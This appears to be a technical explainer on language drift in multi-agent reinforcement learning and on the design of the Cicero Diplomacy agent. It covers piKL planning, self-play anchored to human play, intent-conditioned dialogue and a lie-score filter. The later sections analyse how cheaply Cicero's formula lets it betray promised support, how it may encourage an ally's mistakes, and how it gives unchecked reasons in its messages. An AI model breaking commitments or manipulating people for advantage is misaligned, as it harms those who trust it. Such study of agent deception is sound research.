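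The supervised variant adds human translations to the teachers' training, while the student still imitates only the teacher. It avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared and a similar German score. Its fit to human text improved but remained worse than that of the model trained directly on such text. Mixing human translations into the student's training proved unstable.

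In these games the speaker and listener share one reward and exchange a single message, so neither can gain by misleading the other. In their first paper, Lu and colleagues list "functional drift" as a separate problem, in which an agent agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade. A translation game has no deals, so its scores can't show whether the method would prevent this.

### Several tasks that use the same words

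In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) tried to stabilise the meaning of words by giving agents more than one use for them. They began with a game much like the one with hats and books. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and writes "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. As before, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the instructor and the executor use the words as in English. They prove that the pair ends up with swapped meanings whenever *p* + *q* starts below 1. For example, even an executor that starts at 0.6 ends up with swapped meanings if the instructor starts at 0.3.

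They then added a second task in which the correct buttons are reversed. It has its own instructor, with the same initial habits, but the two tasks share one executor. For example, both instructors might write "push red" for a triangle 30% of the time. In the task where the triangle requires red, the instructor is usually wrong and pulls the executor away from English. In the other task, the triangle requires blue, so the instructor is usually right and pulls the executor towards English by the same amount. These pulls cancel at first. But because the executor reads the words correctly 60% of the time, both instructors earn more by using them correctly. Once they do, both pull the executor towards English.

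With two such tasks, the executor keeps its English whenever *q* starts above 0.5. The proof covers only very simple agents, each described by a single number, and assumes the two instructors start out identical.

For a harder test, the team used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor issues written orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the units. Both first learned from 5,392 games between humans and scripted opponents. The team then trained one executor to maximize reward under the original rules alone and another under three sets of rules that changed the strengths of the units, with a separate instructor for each set.

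The researchers tested for drift by pairing each executor with an instructor that had only imitated humans, since an executor that had given the words new meanings should do badly with it. The single-task executor won 48% of its games and the multitask executor 61%. But the multitask executor had played three times as many games in training, because it played as many under each of three sets of rules as the single-task executor played under one. Given three times as much training, the single-task executor won 59%. When the executors were paired with instructors trained on other versions of the rules, the multitask executor led by 2 to 4 percentage points at equal total training. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore come from extra practice, which also makes an executor better at the game.

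The team also measured drift directly by adding up, across all unit types, the probability that an executor built the wrong unit when ordered to build a particular one. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one, so drift was smaller with the multitask executor but still considerable. The word "swordman" was especially likely to change meaning. Spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, and an executor that built them when ordered to build swordmen did unexpectedly well. The instructors could choose only from the 500 most common human orders, so the experiment tested changes in meaning but not in grammar.

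### Drift in current language models

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning keeps a language model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained some copies by rewarding correct results, with no KL penalty, and others to imitate supplied answers. At similar performance on the new task, the reward-trained models kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the imitation-trained models lost much more.

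This is because this kind of reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from its own answers. In the three-message example, suppose the plain message and the code always succeed and the vague message always fails. Training removes the vague message and scales up the other two in proportion, to about 98% plain and 2% code. Of all the policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, training with a success-or-failure reward ends at this nearest policy. Imitation can end much further away, for instance if all the supplied answers are in code.

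They also found that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for about 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, training a model to imitate answers chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

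This protects English in negotiation only if plain English can earn the full reward. If a code earns 1.0 and a plain message earns 0.5, the only optimal policy is to use the code every time, so that is also the nearest optimal policy. The theorem also assumes that the reward for each message is fixed, but in self-play it changes as the partner learns. The experiments measured benchmark performance, not how readable the dialogue was, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

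Recent training recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual reason for keeping it: training on reward alone can produce degenerate and repetitive outputs. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for materials science, keeps it to protect the model's language and answer format. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a peer-review assistant, keeps it with a coefficient of 0.1.

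*TACLer* (2026) drops the penalty so that a reasoning model can improve further, and cites earlier work in which training remained stable without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the trained model and the reference model did not both fit into the memory of two graphics processors. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty while training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy alone is weak evidence about the language. These are all research projects, and the companies that train the largest models may choose differently.

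In games with conversation, language can deteriorate even with a KL penalty. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on games in which players talk and vote to uncover hidden opponents. The training rewarded wins and penalised KL divergence from the imitation model with a coefficient of 0.02. Before reward training, 19% of the model's speeches were close copies of earlier ones. The share rose to 52% after 120 updates and fell to 24% after 240, but by then 18% of speeches in the training games reused a stock template from another game, twice the original share.

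When a single model controlled both teams, training collapsed after about 90 updates, and its messages ran on until they reached the length limit. This did not happen when the model played one seat alongside frozen copies of the imitation model. The penalty probably did little to discourage the copied speeches, because language models tend to assign high probability to text already in the conversation.

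## Self-play over moves, with human play as the anchor

The Cicero team trained the agent's language model to imitate human messages and used reinforcement learning only for a separate policy and value function. Their inputs were the board and recent orders, without any messages. The self-play games had no dialogue, so a phrase could not become more likely by preceding a good result.

This rules out drift caused by reward, since a private code or a repeated word earned no reward, but it also means that the language model never learned from game results which messages work. Reward still affects the dialogue indirectly, because the value function helps choose the moves Cicero plans, and Cicero bases its messages on them.

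Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues say they left conversations out of training because simulating them throughout would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. But leaving them out creates a problem, because players who can talk make different moves from players who cannot, and the value of a position depends on what agreements its players can reach.

### Agreements the network never sees

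Suppose France wants to attack either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany has privately agreed to support whichever attack France makes. Cicero, playing Italy, does not know which region they chose. A network that predicts each player separately gives each region a 50% chance for France's move and a 50% chance for Germany's support. The two predicted moves therefore match only half the time, and in the other half the network predicts that France attacks without support.

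Cicero's network instead predicts the orders of all seven players together, one at a time, with each prediction depending on the orders before it. Once it has predicted that France moves to Ruhr, it can assign a high probability to Germany supporting that move. It learns this without any conversation as input, because people who had agreed on a plan often submitted matching orders. The training data were 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, about a third of which included dialogue. One of the network's inputs marks whether the players can talk, and the team set it to "yes" for self-play.

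To test whether joint prediction helped, the team had six players choose moves from an imitation policy against one opponent that searched for good moves. The six together took 47% of the score when the policy predicted each player's moves separately, and 52% when it predicted them jointly.

The joint policy captures only what players in similar positions usually do. If France and Germany have just quarrelled in private, the network cannot take that into account until their moves show it.

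### Predicting players with piKL

A model trained only to imitate human play is easily misled by false messages. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model learned to treat them as evidence of one.

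Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a planning algorithm that also considers how good each move is for the player who makes it. It treats a turn as a small game in which player *i* has the utility

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected score, π_i is its policy, and π_−i stands for the other players' policies. The anchor policy τ_i comes from imitating humans, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. The algorithm predicts that the player will do what people usually do when λ is very large, and whatever scores best when λ is close to zero.

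If the other players' policies were fixed, the best policy would have the same exponential form as in KL-penalised training, with λ in place of β. But each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate move *a*, compute Q(a), its expected score against the other players' current policies.
2. Form a new policy proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).
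3. Average this policy with those from all earlier rounds.

The two drivers on a narrow road each score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of local drivers keep right, and λ is 0.5. In the first round there are no scores yet, so both drivers follow the anchor and keep right 80% of the time. In the second, keeping right succeeds 80% of the time and keeping left 20%. The odds of keeping right rise from 4:1 to about 13:1, a probability of 93%, and averaging the two rounds gives about 87%. Over further rounds, the probability of keeping right settles at around 96%.

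With λ at 0.1, both drivers end up keeping right almost every time. Keeping left would also be an equilibrium at that value, but piKL starts from the human policy and moves from there. The anchor therefore leads the drivers to the side that local people use, which reward could not do in this game.

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this kind of control in five small two-player zero-sum games. In one of them, Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a jack at any rate from zero to a third without lowering their average payoff. When Leal set the reference policy to a chosen equilibrium, self-play settled very close to it, with an average error of 0.007 in the probability that distinguishes the equilibria. A fixed reference that was not an equilibrium still steered the result, but made the final policy easier to exploit.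 Human Diplomacy play is probably not an equilibrium either, so anchoring to it may also make an agent easier to exploit. Within each of Leal's games, all equilibria give a player the same average payoff, which isn't true of Diplomacy.

Theory gives only a loose guarantee that piKL stays near human play. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's divergence from the anchor ends up no greater than the maximum reward divided by λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.1, that bound is 10. A player could stay within it while always making a move that people choose once in 22,000 times, so the evidence that piKL stays close to human play has to come from experiments.

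People also differ in how readily they leave their habits or break their promises for a better score. Cicero therefore uses a variant called DiL-piKL, in which each player draws a λ at random in every round from six values spaced at equal ratios from 0.001 to 0.3.

For example, suppose Austria has promised to support Italy. The imitation model has read the conversation and gives support 90% and an attack on Italy 10%, but the attack would raise Austria's expected score by 0.02. If that gain stays fixed, each λ gives a different prediction:

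| λ | Predicted chance that Austria attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.003 | 99% |
| 0.010 | 46% |
| 0.031 | 18% |
| 0.096 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 11% |

The average is about 47%. Austria's promise still affects the prediction, since it would be 100% without the anchor, but Cicero would not rely on the promise.

When the value estimates for a position vary widely, the planner raises λ roughly in proportion, because the researchers had informally noticed that people seemed less sensitive to small differences in such positions. On the first turn, the planner also multiplies λ by ten so that Cicero predicts and plays about the same variety of openings that people play.

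### Evidence from games without talk

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in no-press Diplomacy, where a good result cannot come from persuasive messages. They compared several values of λ, measuring how well the agent predicted moves in 226 human games and how it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a smaller penalty (λ = 0.001), it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA, trained without human games, predicted only 29% of human orders correctly.

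These experiments used piKL only to plan, with a value function learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues then used DiL-piKL within self-play in their no-press paper. Their agent, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does, except that on each turn it computes its policies with a penalty for departing from a fixed human anchor. The team trained two versions, which differ in the λ values players could have during training.

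They entered both versions in a tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to maximize its score against players that follow the imitation policy. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. If all seven players were equally skilled, each would average a score of 14.3%.

| Agent | λ in training | Score against a pool of agents | Score against people |
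|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | 0 for itself, near-infinite for others | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | no anchor | 13% | 13% |

With 50 games per agent, the scores against people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clear, but the gap with BRBot could be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot comes mostly from the larger test against other agents. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to BRBot's assumption that people make serious mistakes as often as the imitation policy does.

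Self-play needed the penalty even when it started from human play. An agent called DNVI, which started from the imitation policy and trained without the penalty, scored 15% against the pool. Its predictions of human moves got worse during training, while those of Diplodocus-High stayed accurate.

Three expert players also reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about much else. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, and one thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperation. The anchor keeps moves close to human habits, but that does not necessarily make an agent a good ally.

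Researchers have since applied the method to other models and settings. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce policies found by piKL, and reported that it beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with 1.5% of the training data. The percentage is uncertain because they estimated the amount of Cicero's training data from its computing hardware. The comparison also leaves out dialogue, which Cicero was designed for.

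*SPACeR* (2025) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describe self-play for driving agents with a similar penalty.

### Learning what a position is worth

Cicero's planner uses an estimate of how good a position is for each player if everyone continues in a roughly human way. The human games provide only about 100,000 final results, and each is a very noisy measure of a position many turns earlier. Self-play supplies far more positions, but without an anchor to human play, the value function would be trained to estimate what positions are worth to players with conventions very unlike human ones.

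Diplodocus has a separate anchor for each player, which would lose the link between France's attack and Germany's support. For Cicero, the team replaced these with one anchor τ over everyone's moves together. If **a** is a full set of moves by all players and a_i is player *i*'s part of it, the target policy is

p(**a**) ∝ τ(**a**) exp(Σ Q_i(a_i)/λ),

with the sum running over the players. The team calls this Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL.

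In the earlier example, suppose the human anchor gives 45% to France and Germany both choosing Ruhr, 45% to both choosing Munich, and 5% to each mismatch. Ruhr is worth 0.03 more than Munich to France, Germany has no preference, and λ is 0.03. France's probability of choosing Ruhr then rises from 50% to 73%. Germany also supports Ruhr more often, and the two still match 90% of the time. With separate anchors, France would shift by the same amount, but Germany would still support each attack half the time.

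The full calculation is too large for Diplomacy. With 35 candidate moves for each player, one turn has about 64 billion combinations. The team used an approximation that takes one small step towards p at every position in the self-play games. On each turn, the program:

1. estimates each player's moves by sampling replies from the current joint policy and applying the value function to the positions that follow;
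2. samples sets of moves that approximate p, with λ fixed at 0.03;
3. stores these moves and the expected scores as training examples for the policy and the value function;
4. plays one of the sampled sets and goes on to the next turn.

The human anchor stays the same throughout training, so every new target is a reweighting of human play. If the program replaced the anchor with each improved policy, small departures from human play could add up to a large one.

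Cicero's resulting value function did better than two alternatives against players who coordinate. Against six imitation players whose moves came from a joint policy, an agent scored 55% with Cicero's value function, 47% with one trained by the Diplodocus method, and 46% with one learned by imitation. Against a pool of agents that chose their moves independently, the agent scored 22% with Cicero's value function and 26% with the Diplodocus version. This would be expected if training had made Cicero's value estimates depend on coordination.

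Bakhtin and colleagues also tested what self-play contributed to the complete agent. They replaced the value function with one learned only from human games and ran this version in 280 games against six imitation agents that could also talk. It scored 25.8%, compared with 32.0% for the full Cicero. The standard errors are 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, so the drop of about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without the self-play value function scored 8.2%, well below an equal share.

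So self-play made Cicero considerably stronger even though no training game contained a message. But the team tested this only against other programs, not against people. The account of the test is also too brief to show whether the team removed the self-play policy along with the value function.

### Planning with private conversations

Cicero's planner uses dialogue when it plays a real game. A separate imitation model takes Cicero's conversations and the board as input, and its predictions serve as the anchor. A message can therefore change Cicero's predictions and actions without retraining.

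In one test position, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts on fair terms, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack and keeps fighting. If England accepts on condition that French armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

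The planner must also keep track of who knows what. If Cicero, as Italy, has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, the predicted French moves should not respond to that conversation. Cicero therefore plans separately with each of the other players. For each pair, it:

1. computes anchors for itself and the other player from the board, the recent orders and the conversation between them;
2. collects 30 candidate moves per player from the anchor and 30 from the self-play policy, which may include good moves that people overlook, and keeps the 35 that the anchor rates most likely;
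3. runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between the two, while the self-play policy fills in the other five players' moves.

This gives a prediction for each of the other players, but the predictions are separate, so allies may again fail to match. To restore the links, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and weights each one by

probability under the joint self-play policy / product of the players' separate probabilities under that policy.

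Suppose the self-play policy has the same 45% and 5% figures for France and Germany. Each player chooses each region half the time, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives 25% for every combination. A match therefore gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and a mismatch gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Now suppose Cicero infers from its conversation with France that there is an 80% chance France will attack Ruhr, but has learned nothing from Germany. The weighting raises Cicero's estimate of the chance that Germany supports an attack on Ruhr from 50% to 74%, so what France reveals about its plan also informs Cicero's prediction for France's ally.

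Cicero used conversation to coordinate its moves with other players, though less successfully than people did. In its league games, an average of 2.6 support orders per game between Cicero and another player matched the move they were meant to support. The average would have been 2.1 if Cicero had chosen its orders at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, and 1.6 with orders from Diplodocus-High, which ignores dialogue. Human players averaged 3.5.

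### How loosely a promise binds the final move

Once Cicero has predicted the other players' moves, it chooses its own move *a* to maximise

u(a) + 0.003 log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score against those predictions and τ(a) is the probability of the move under the anchor that has read the dialogue. The logarithm is natural. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest result.

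Suppose Cicero has promised Italy support, and the anchor gives the promised move a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal 0.1. The second term is about −0.0003 for the promised move and −0.0069 for the betrayal. Cicero betrays Italy if doing so raises its expected score by more than the difference, 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.0066, which is less than 5% of the average score in a seven-player game (0.143).

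In the endgame where the powers hold 12, 12 and 10 centres, taking one centre from the smallest power would raise a larger power's share from about 37% to 43%. If the game might end there, an extra one-in-nine chance of taking that centre would be worth about 0.0066.

A more binding promise does not change this much, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability:

| Anchor probability of promised move | Anchor probability of betrayal | Gain needed for betrayal |
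|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.0066 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0138 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0207 |

Even when people would almost never break the promise, a gain of about 15% of an average score outweighs it. Bakhtin and colleagues say the term makes Cicero prefer moves that fit the dialogue when several have similar values. On the first turn, the tenfold increase in λ appears to apply to Cicero's own choice as well, which would raise the threshold in the example from 0.0066 to 0.066.

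Cicero is also more likely to break its own promises than it predicts other players are. In the earlier example, Austria could gain 0.02 by breaking its promise, and Cicero predicted a 47% chance that it would. In Austria's place, with the same probabilities and the same gain, Cicero would attack every time. The team deliberately used a small λ for choosing Cicero's own moves, so that it could depart from the most human-like move when that move was poor.

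Past talk affects the choice in other ways too. If the anchor assigns a betrayal so low a probability that it falls outside the 35 candidates, Cicero can't choose it, however much Cicero would gain. Talk also changes u(a) by changing the predicted moves of the other players. An Italian attack that relies on Cicero's support may make that support more valuable to Cicero, or it may leave Italy's own centres undefended and make betrayal more attractive.

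The formula does not directly reward honesty. The anchor reflects what people did after similar conversations, including when they broke their word, so a promise that people often break has little effect on the anchor.

The planner may also underestimate how much a betrayal will hurt Cicero later in the game. Its value function uses the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. Given the same board and orders, Cicero's estimated future score after attacking Italy is the same whether or not it had promised Italy support. But an Italian player who remembers the promise may refuse to cooperate for the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue would affect later relationships, so it could break a promise for a small estimated gain and end up worse off.

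## Generating messages from a chosen set of moves

Cicero links its move planner to its dialogue model through an *intent*, a set of moves for itself and the player it is writing to. The dialogue model receives the intent as text, along with the board and the conversation, and writes a message to fit. If the intent has Italy moving from Greece to Bulgaria with Austrian support from Serbia, Italy's message might ask Austria for that support.

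Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for this design. A model that only imitates people proposes the moves people usually propose, whereas the planner can search for better ones. The dialogue model also no longer has to work out which moves are legal or sensible, so it should make fewer mistakes about them.

### What counts as a message's intent

A message has intent *z* if *z* is the most likely set of moves for the sender and the recipient, assuming neither says anything more after the recipient gets the message. The moves run from the current turn through the next turn in which units can move. An intent includes orders for all the units of both players, even when the message mentions only one of them.

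Messages with different wording can share an intent. "Could you support me into Bulgaria?" and "Thanks for the support into Bulgaria" both fit the same moves.

Taken literally, the definition could label a lie with the liar's hidden plan, since that is what the liar will most likely do. The team wanted labels that match what a message says. Suppose players promise support 100 times but attack instead in 20 of those cases. Labels based on the players' final orders would mark those 20 promises as "attack", and a model trained on those labels would learn to promise support when it plans to attack. Labels based on what the messages say would mark all 100 promises as "support".

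### Labelling twelve million messages

The 12.9 million messages in the human games were not labeled with intents, so the team trained a separate network, the *intent model*, to supply them. It predicts the players' orders from the board and a conversation.

In one of the paper's examples, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France replies that its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that attack instead. England's order at the end of the turn therefore differs from what its first message offered.

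To label the first message, the program cuts the conversation immediately after it, so the intent model cannot use France's reply. It then adds an invented message from each player, "I've entered those orders," so that the two appear to have just agreed. The intent model predicts that the French unit in Belgium will hold with support from the English fleet. When the program labels England's later message, the history includes France's reply, and the model instead predicts an attack on Holland with English support.

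The invented agreement matters most for requests that the recipient would probably refuse. After the message "please give me Serbia" alone, Austria would most likely keep Serbia, but the invented agreement shifts the label towards Austria giving it up.

The program predicts the sender's orders from all the sender's conversations so far, but it predicts the recipient's orders only from its conversation with the sender. This treats the recipient as if it were coordinating only with the sender.

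### The lie score

The intent model learns from the orders people actually gave, and some of those people had lied about their plans in their messages. If trained on enough broken promises, the model would sometimes predict an attack after a promise of support. The team therefore removed the turns in which a player's messages seemed least likely to match their orders.

They had no labels for lies, so they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint. For the position *s* and dialogue *D* of turn *t*, the lie score is

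L(s_t, D_t) = max over i, j of Σ P_i→j(m | s_{t+1}, D_t),

where the sum runs over a set of messages *m* such as "you lied to me last turn". P_i→j is the probability that player *i* sends *m* to player *j* at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see the new position. It comes from a dialogue model trained without intents.

Suppose Austria promises to support Italy in Bulgaria. If Austria gives that support, the model might assign a combined probability of one in 100,000 to messages from Italy complaining of a broken promise. If Austria attacks Greece instead, the probability might be one in 1,000. Both numbers are tiny because Italy could write so many other things, but only the ranking matters, since the team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

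The method can catch a lie even when the victim never complained about it. It probably also removes some honest players who changed their minds, since their partners might complain in the same way. That does little harm here, because those players' orders don't match their messages either. The method is likely to miss lies that do no visible damage by the next turn. The team chose the 5% cutoff, and it is not an estimate of how often people lie.

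The team removed these turns only from the intent model's training data. The finished intent model then labelled every message in the dialogue data, including the lies.

To test the labels, the researchers marked the orders described in 194 messages by hand. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" received the order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They then counted how often the intent model's prediction contained the marked orders:

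| Intent model | Predictions containing the marked orders |
|---|---|
| Simplest version | 77% |
| Started from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Also with invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Also with the highest lie scores removed | 97% |

On a set of this size, removing the suspected lies cut the errors from about 14 messages to about 6. That is a small number for judging the lie score, and the paper gives no direct measure of how well the score detects lies. The test also ignores every order that the message did not mention. A message such as "sounds good" describes no orders, so the test provides little evidence of how well the program labels vague messages.

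### Training the dialogue model to use intents

The dialogue model started as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text. The team trained it further on the messages from 40,408 Diplomacy games. For each message *y*, it receives the intent *z* and a long text *x*, which contains the sender's conversations with all six other players, the current position, recent orders, the sender's skill rating and details such as the time since the last message. Training minimises

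L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_k | x, z, y_<k),

where the sum runs over the words *y_k* of the message and *y_<k* stands for the words before each one. This is ordinary imitation with *z* as an extra input. Suppose the next word is "Bulgaria", and the model gives it a probability of 20% without the intent and 80% with it. The loss on that word falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so training strengthens the model's use of the intent wherever it helps predict the wording.

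A model that received only the conversation had a perplexity of 8.02 on messages held back from training. Adding the game state lowered this to 7.94, and adding intents as well lowered it to 7.70. The reduction from intents was three times the reduction from the game state, but still small in absolute terms, probably because most words in a message would be the same whatever the moves.

But the intent model read each message before labelling it, so the label contains information about the message the dialogue model has to predict. The lower perplexity is good evidence that the dialogue model uses intents, but not that Cicero can better predict what people will say before they say it.

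The way Cicero uses the trained model follows from an identity that splits ordinary imitation into two steps:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x),

with the sum running over possible intents. P(z | x) is the probability that a person in this situation would write a message with intent *z*, and the team trained another network, the *imitation intent model*, to estimate it. If Cicero drew *z* from this network and then wrote a message, it would imitate people. In play, Cicero instead takes the current turn's moves largely from its planner and leaves P(y | x, z) as it is. Reward can therefore change which moves Cicero talks about but not how it words them.

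### Choosing the intent during a game

Cicero chooses the two halves of an intent by different rules. Its own half is the single move it currently plans to play. Bakhtin and colleagues had the planner output one move rather than a range of possible moves so that Cicero's messages would be consistent with its behaviour.

The move chosen for the recipient is closer to a proposal. Cicero considers only moves that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable move under both the planner's prediction for the recipient and the imitation intent model. From these, it picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score, assuming Cicero plays its own planned move.

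For example, suppose Cicero is Italy and plans to move from Greece to Bulgaria. Austria has four options:

| Austria's move | Planner's prediction | Imitation intent model | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in Serbia | 50% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Support Italy into Bulgaria | 30% | 45% | 0.20 |
| Attack Greece | 18% | 1% | 0.12 |
| Abandon Serbia to Italy | 2% | 20% | 0.23 |

The thresholds are 5% for the planner's prediction and 4.5% for the imitation intent model. Abandoning Serbia would be the best move for Cicero, but the planner gives less than a 5% probability that Austria would do it. Attacking Greece falls below the intent model's threshold because people in Italy's place rarely write a message that suggests it. Of the two remaining moves, support is better for Cicero, so Cicero asks for it even though it predicts that Austria will hold.

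The planner's prediction gives weight to moves that benefit the recipient, so many of Cicero's proposals should be good for both sides. But Cicero may also propose a move just because people often make it. If Austria is likely to make a mistake that helps Italy, Cicero can write a message that encourages it.

If no move qualifies, Cicero uses the imitation intent model's most likely move for the recipient. Cicero also draws one move for each player from that model before planning starts, so that the planner's options always include at least one that fits the conversation.

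The planner chooses moves only for the current turn. Given those moves, the imitation intent model predicts the moves people would most likely be discussing for later turns. The team did this to save time, and because the position after the current turn is too uncertain for careful planning to help much. Cicero's statements about what it will do next year are therefore based on a prediction of what people would discuss, and Cicero has no plan of its own for those statements to match or contradict.

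Cicero's half of the intent is its real plan, which causes problems when that plan is hostile. If Cicero plans to attack Greece and writes to Italy, the intent includes the attack, and the message may reveal it. People also rarely tell their victims about an attack in advance, so the dialogue model has few examples to learn from and can write strange messages. Cicero relies on filters to catch many of these messages before they go out.

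Intents also affect whom Cicero writes to. A network trained on when people send messages controls whether Cicero sends one, but it does not take the intent as input, and people in the data often missed chances to coordinate. The team therefore made Cicero try to write to a player whenever its initial intent included either of the two supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two years of the game, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

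League games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce. To keep up, Cicero ran each conversation on a separate machine and used another to update its orders. It reused an intent for several messages if nothing new had arrived from other players. A message could therefore be based on a slightly old plan, and messages sent to two players at about the same time could be based on different ones.

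### How experts rated the messages

The team compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations taken from human games. Two expert players judged whether each unfiltered message was consistent with the board position, whether it was consistent with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than an average player's message. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

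| Model's inputs | Consistent with position | Consistent with plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 78 (61.90%) | 96 (76.19%) | 26 (20.64%) |
| Conversation and game state | 106 (84.13%) | 105 (83.33%) | 37 (29.37%) |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 110 (87.30%) | 117 (92.86%) | 47 (37.30%) |

Adding intents cut the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. If the messages are treated as independent samples, this difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Intents also improved consistency with the position by 4 messages (0.7 standard errors) and quality by 10 (1.3 standard errors), but these gains are less certain. Most of the improvement in consistency with the position came from giving the model the game state.

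The raters were authors of the paper. They knew that programs had written all the messages, but not which program had written each one. They had also picked interesting situations to rate, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns.

The model in the top row scored 76% even though it received neither the plan nor the board. This is partly because a conversation often reveals what the players are about to do, and probably also because many messages are consistent with any plan. For example, "What are you thinking this turn?" is consistent with both supporting Italy and attacking it. A model could therefore score well on plan consistency with messages that are barely informative.

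Simulated games do not show that intents help Cicero win. Against six imitation agents, the full Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or any filters scored 35.5%. The standard errors are 1.7 and 1.8 points, so the two may be equally strong. When both versions were set to send about four times as many messages, they scored 50.4% and 52.0%.

Bakhtin and colleagues think these opponents responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, and the imitation agents seem to have learned to cooperate with anyone who sends many messages. Games against them therefore can't test whether a message makes sense. People would notice if a message didn't make sense, but the paper reports no games between people and a version without intents.

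### What an intent leaves out

The paper includes a training example in which Turkey writes to Austria. The intent has a Turkish fleet moving from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea, with support from the Austrian fleet in Greece. Turkey asks for this support and adds a reason: "i can't have italy in the AEG" (the Aegean). The intent includes the request but not the reason, which a model could infer from the nearby Italian fleets listed in its input. When Cicero gives a reason like this in a game, the planner has not checked whether it is true or whether it is the real reason for the move.

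Questions have a similar problem. Cicero asks them in imitation of people, but the planner cannot determine that knowing Russia's next move would be useful and then have the dialogue model ask about it. It also cannot choose what information to reveal. An intent does not include the moves of third parties either. If Cicero tells Austria that Turkey is about to attack, the claim comes from the dialogue model, and its accuracy depends on what the model can infer from the board and the conversations.

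The intent does not specify tone either. To influence it, the team set the skill rating in the dialogue model's input to the highest of five levels during play, so that the model would imitate strong players. They also inserted two messages written by experts into the conversation history before Cicero's opening message to another player, for the model to imitate. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, judges preferred the messages generated with these examples 73% of the time.

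Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would specify a tone, a third party's moves or a particular subset of moves to discuss. They rejected the idea because such intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. Richer intents are also more likely to produce combinations absent from the dialogue model's training data.

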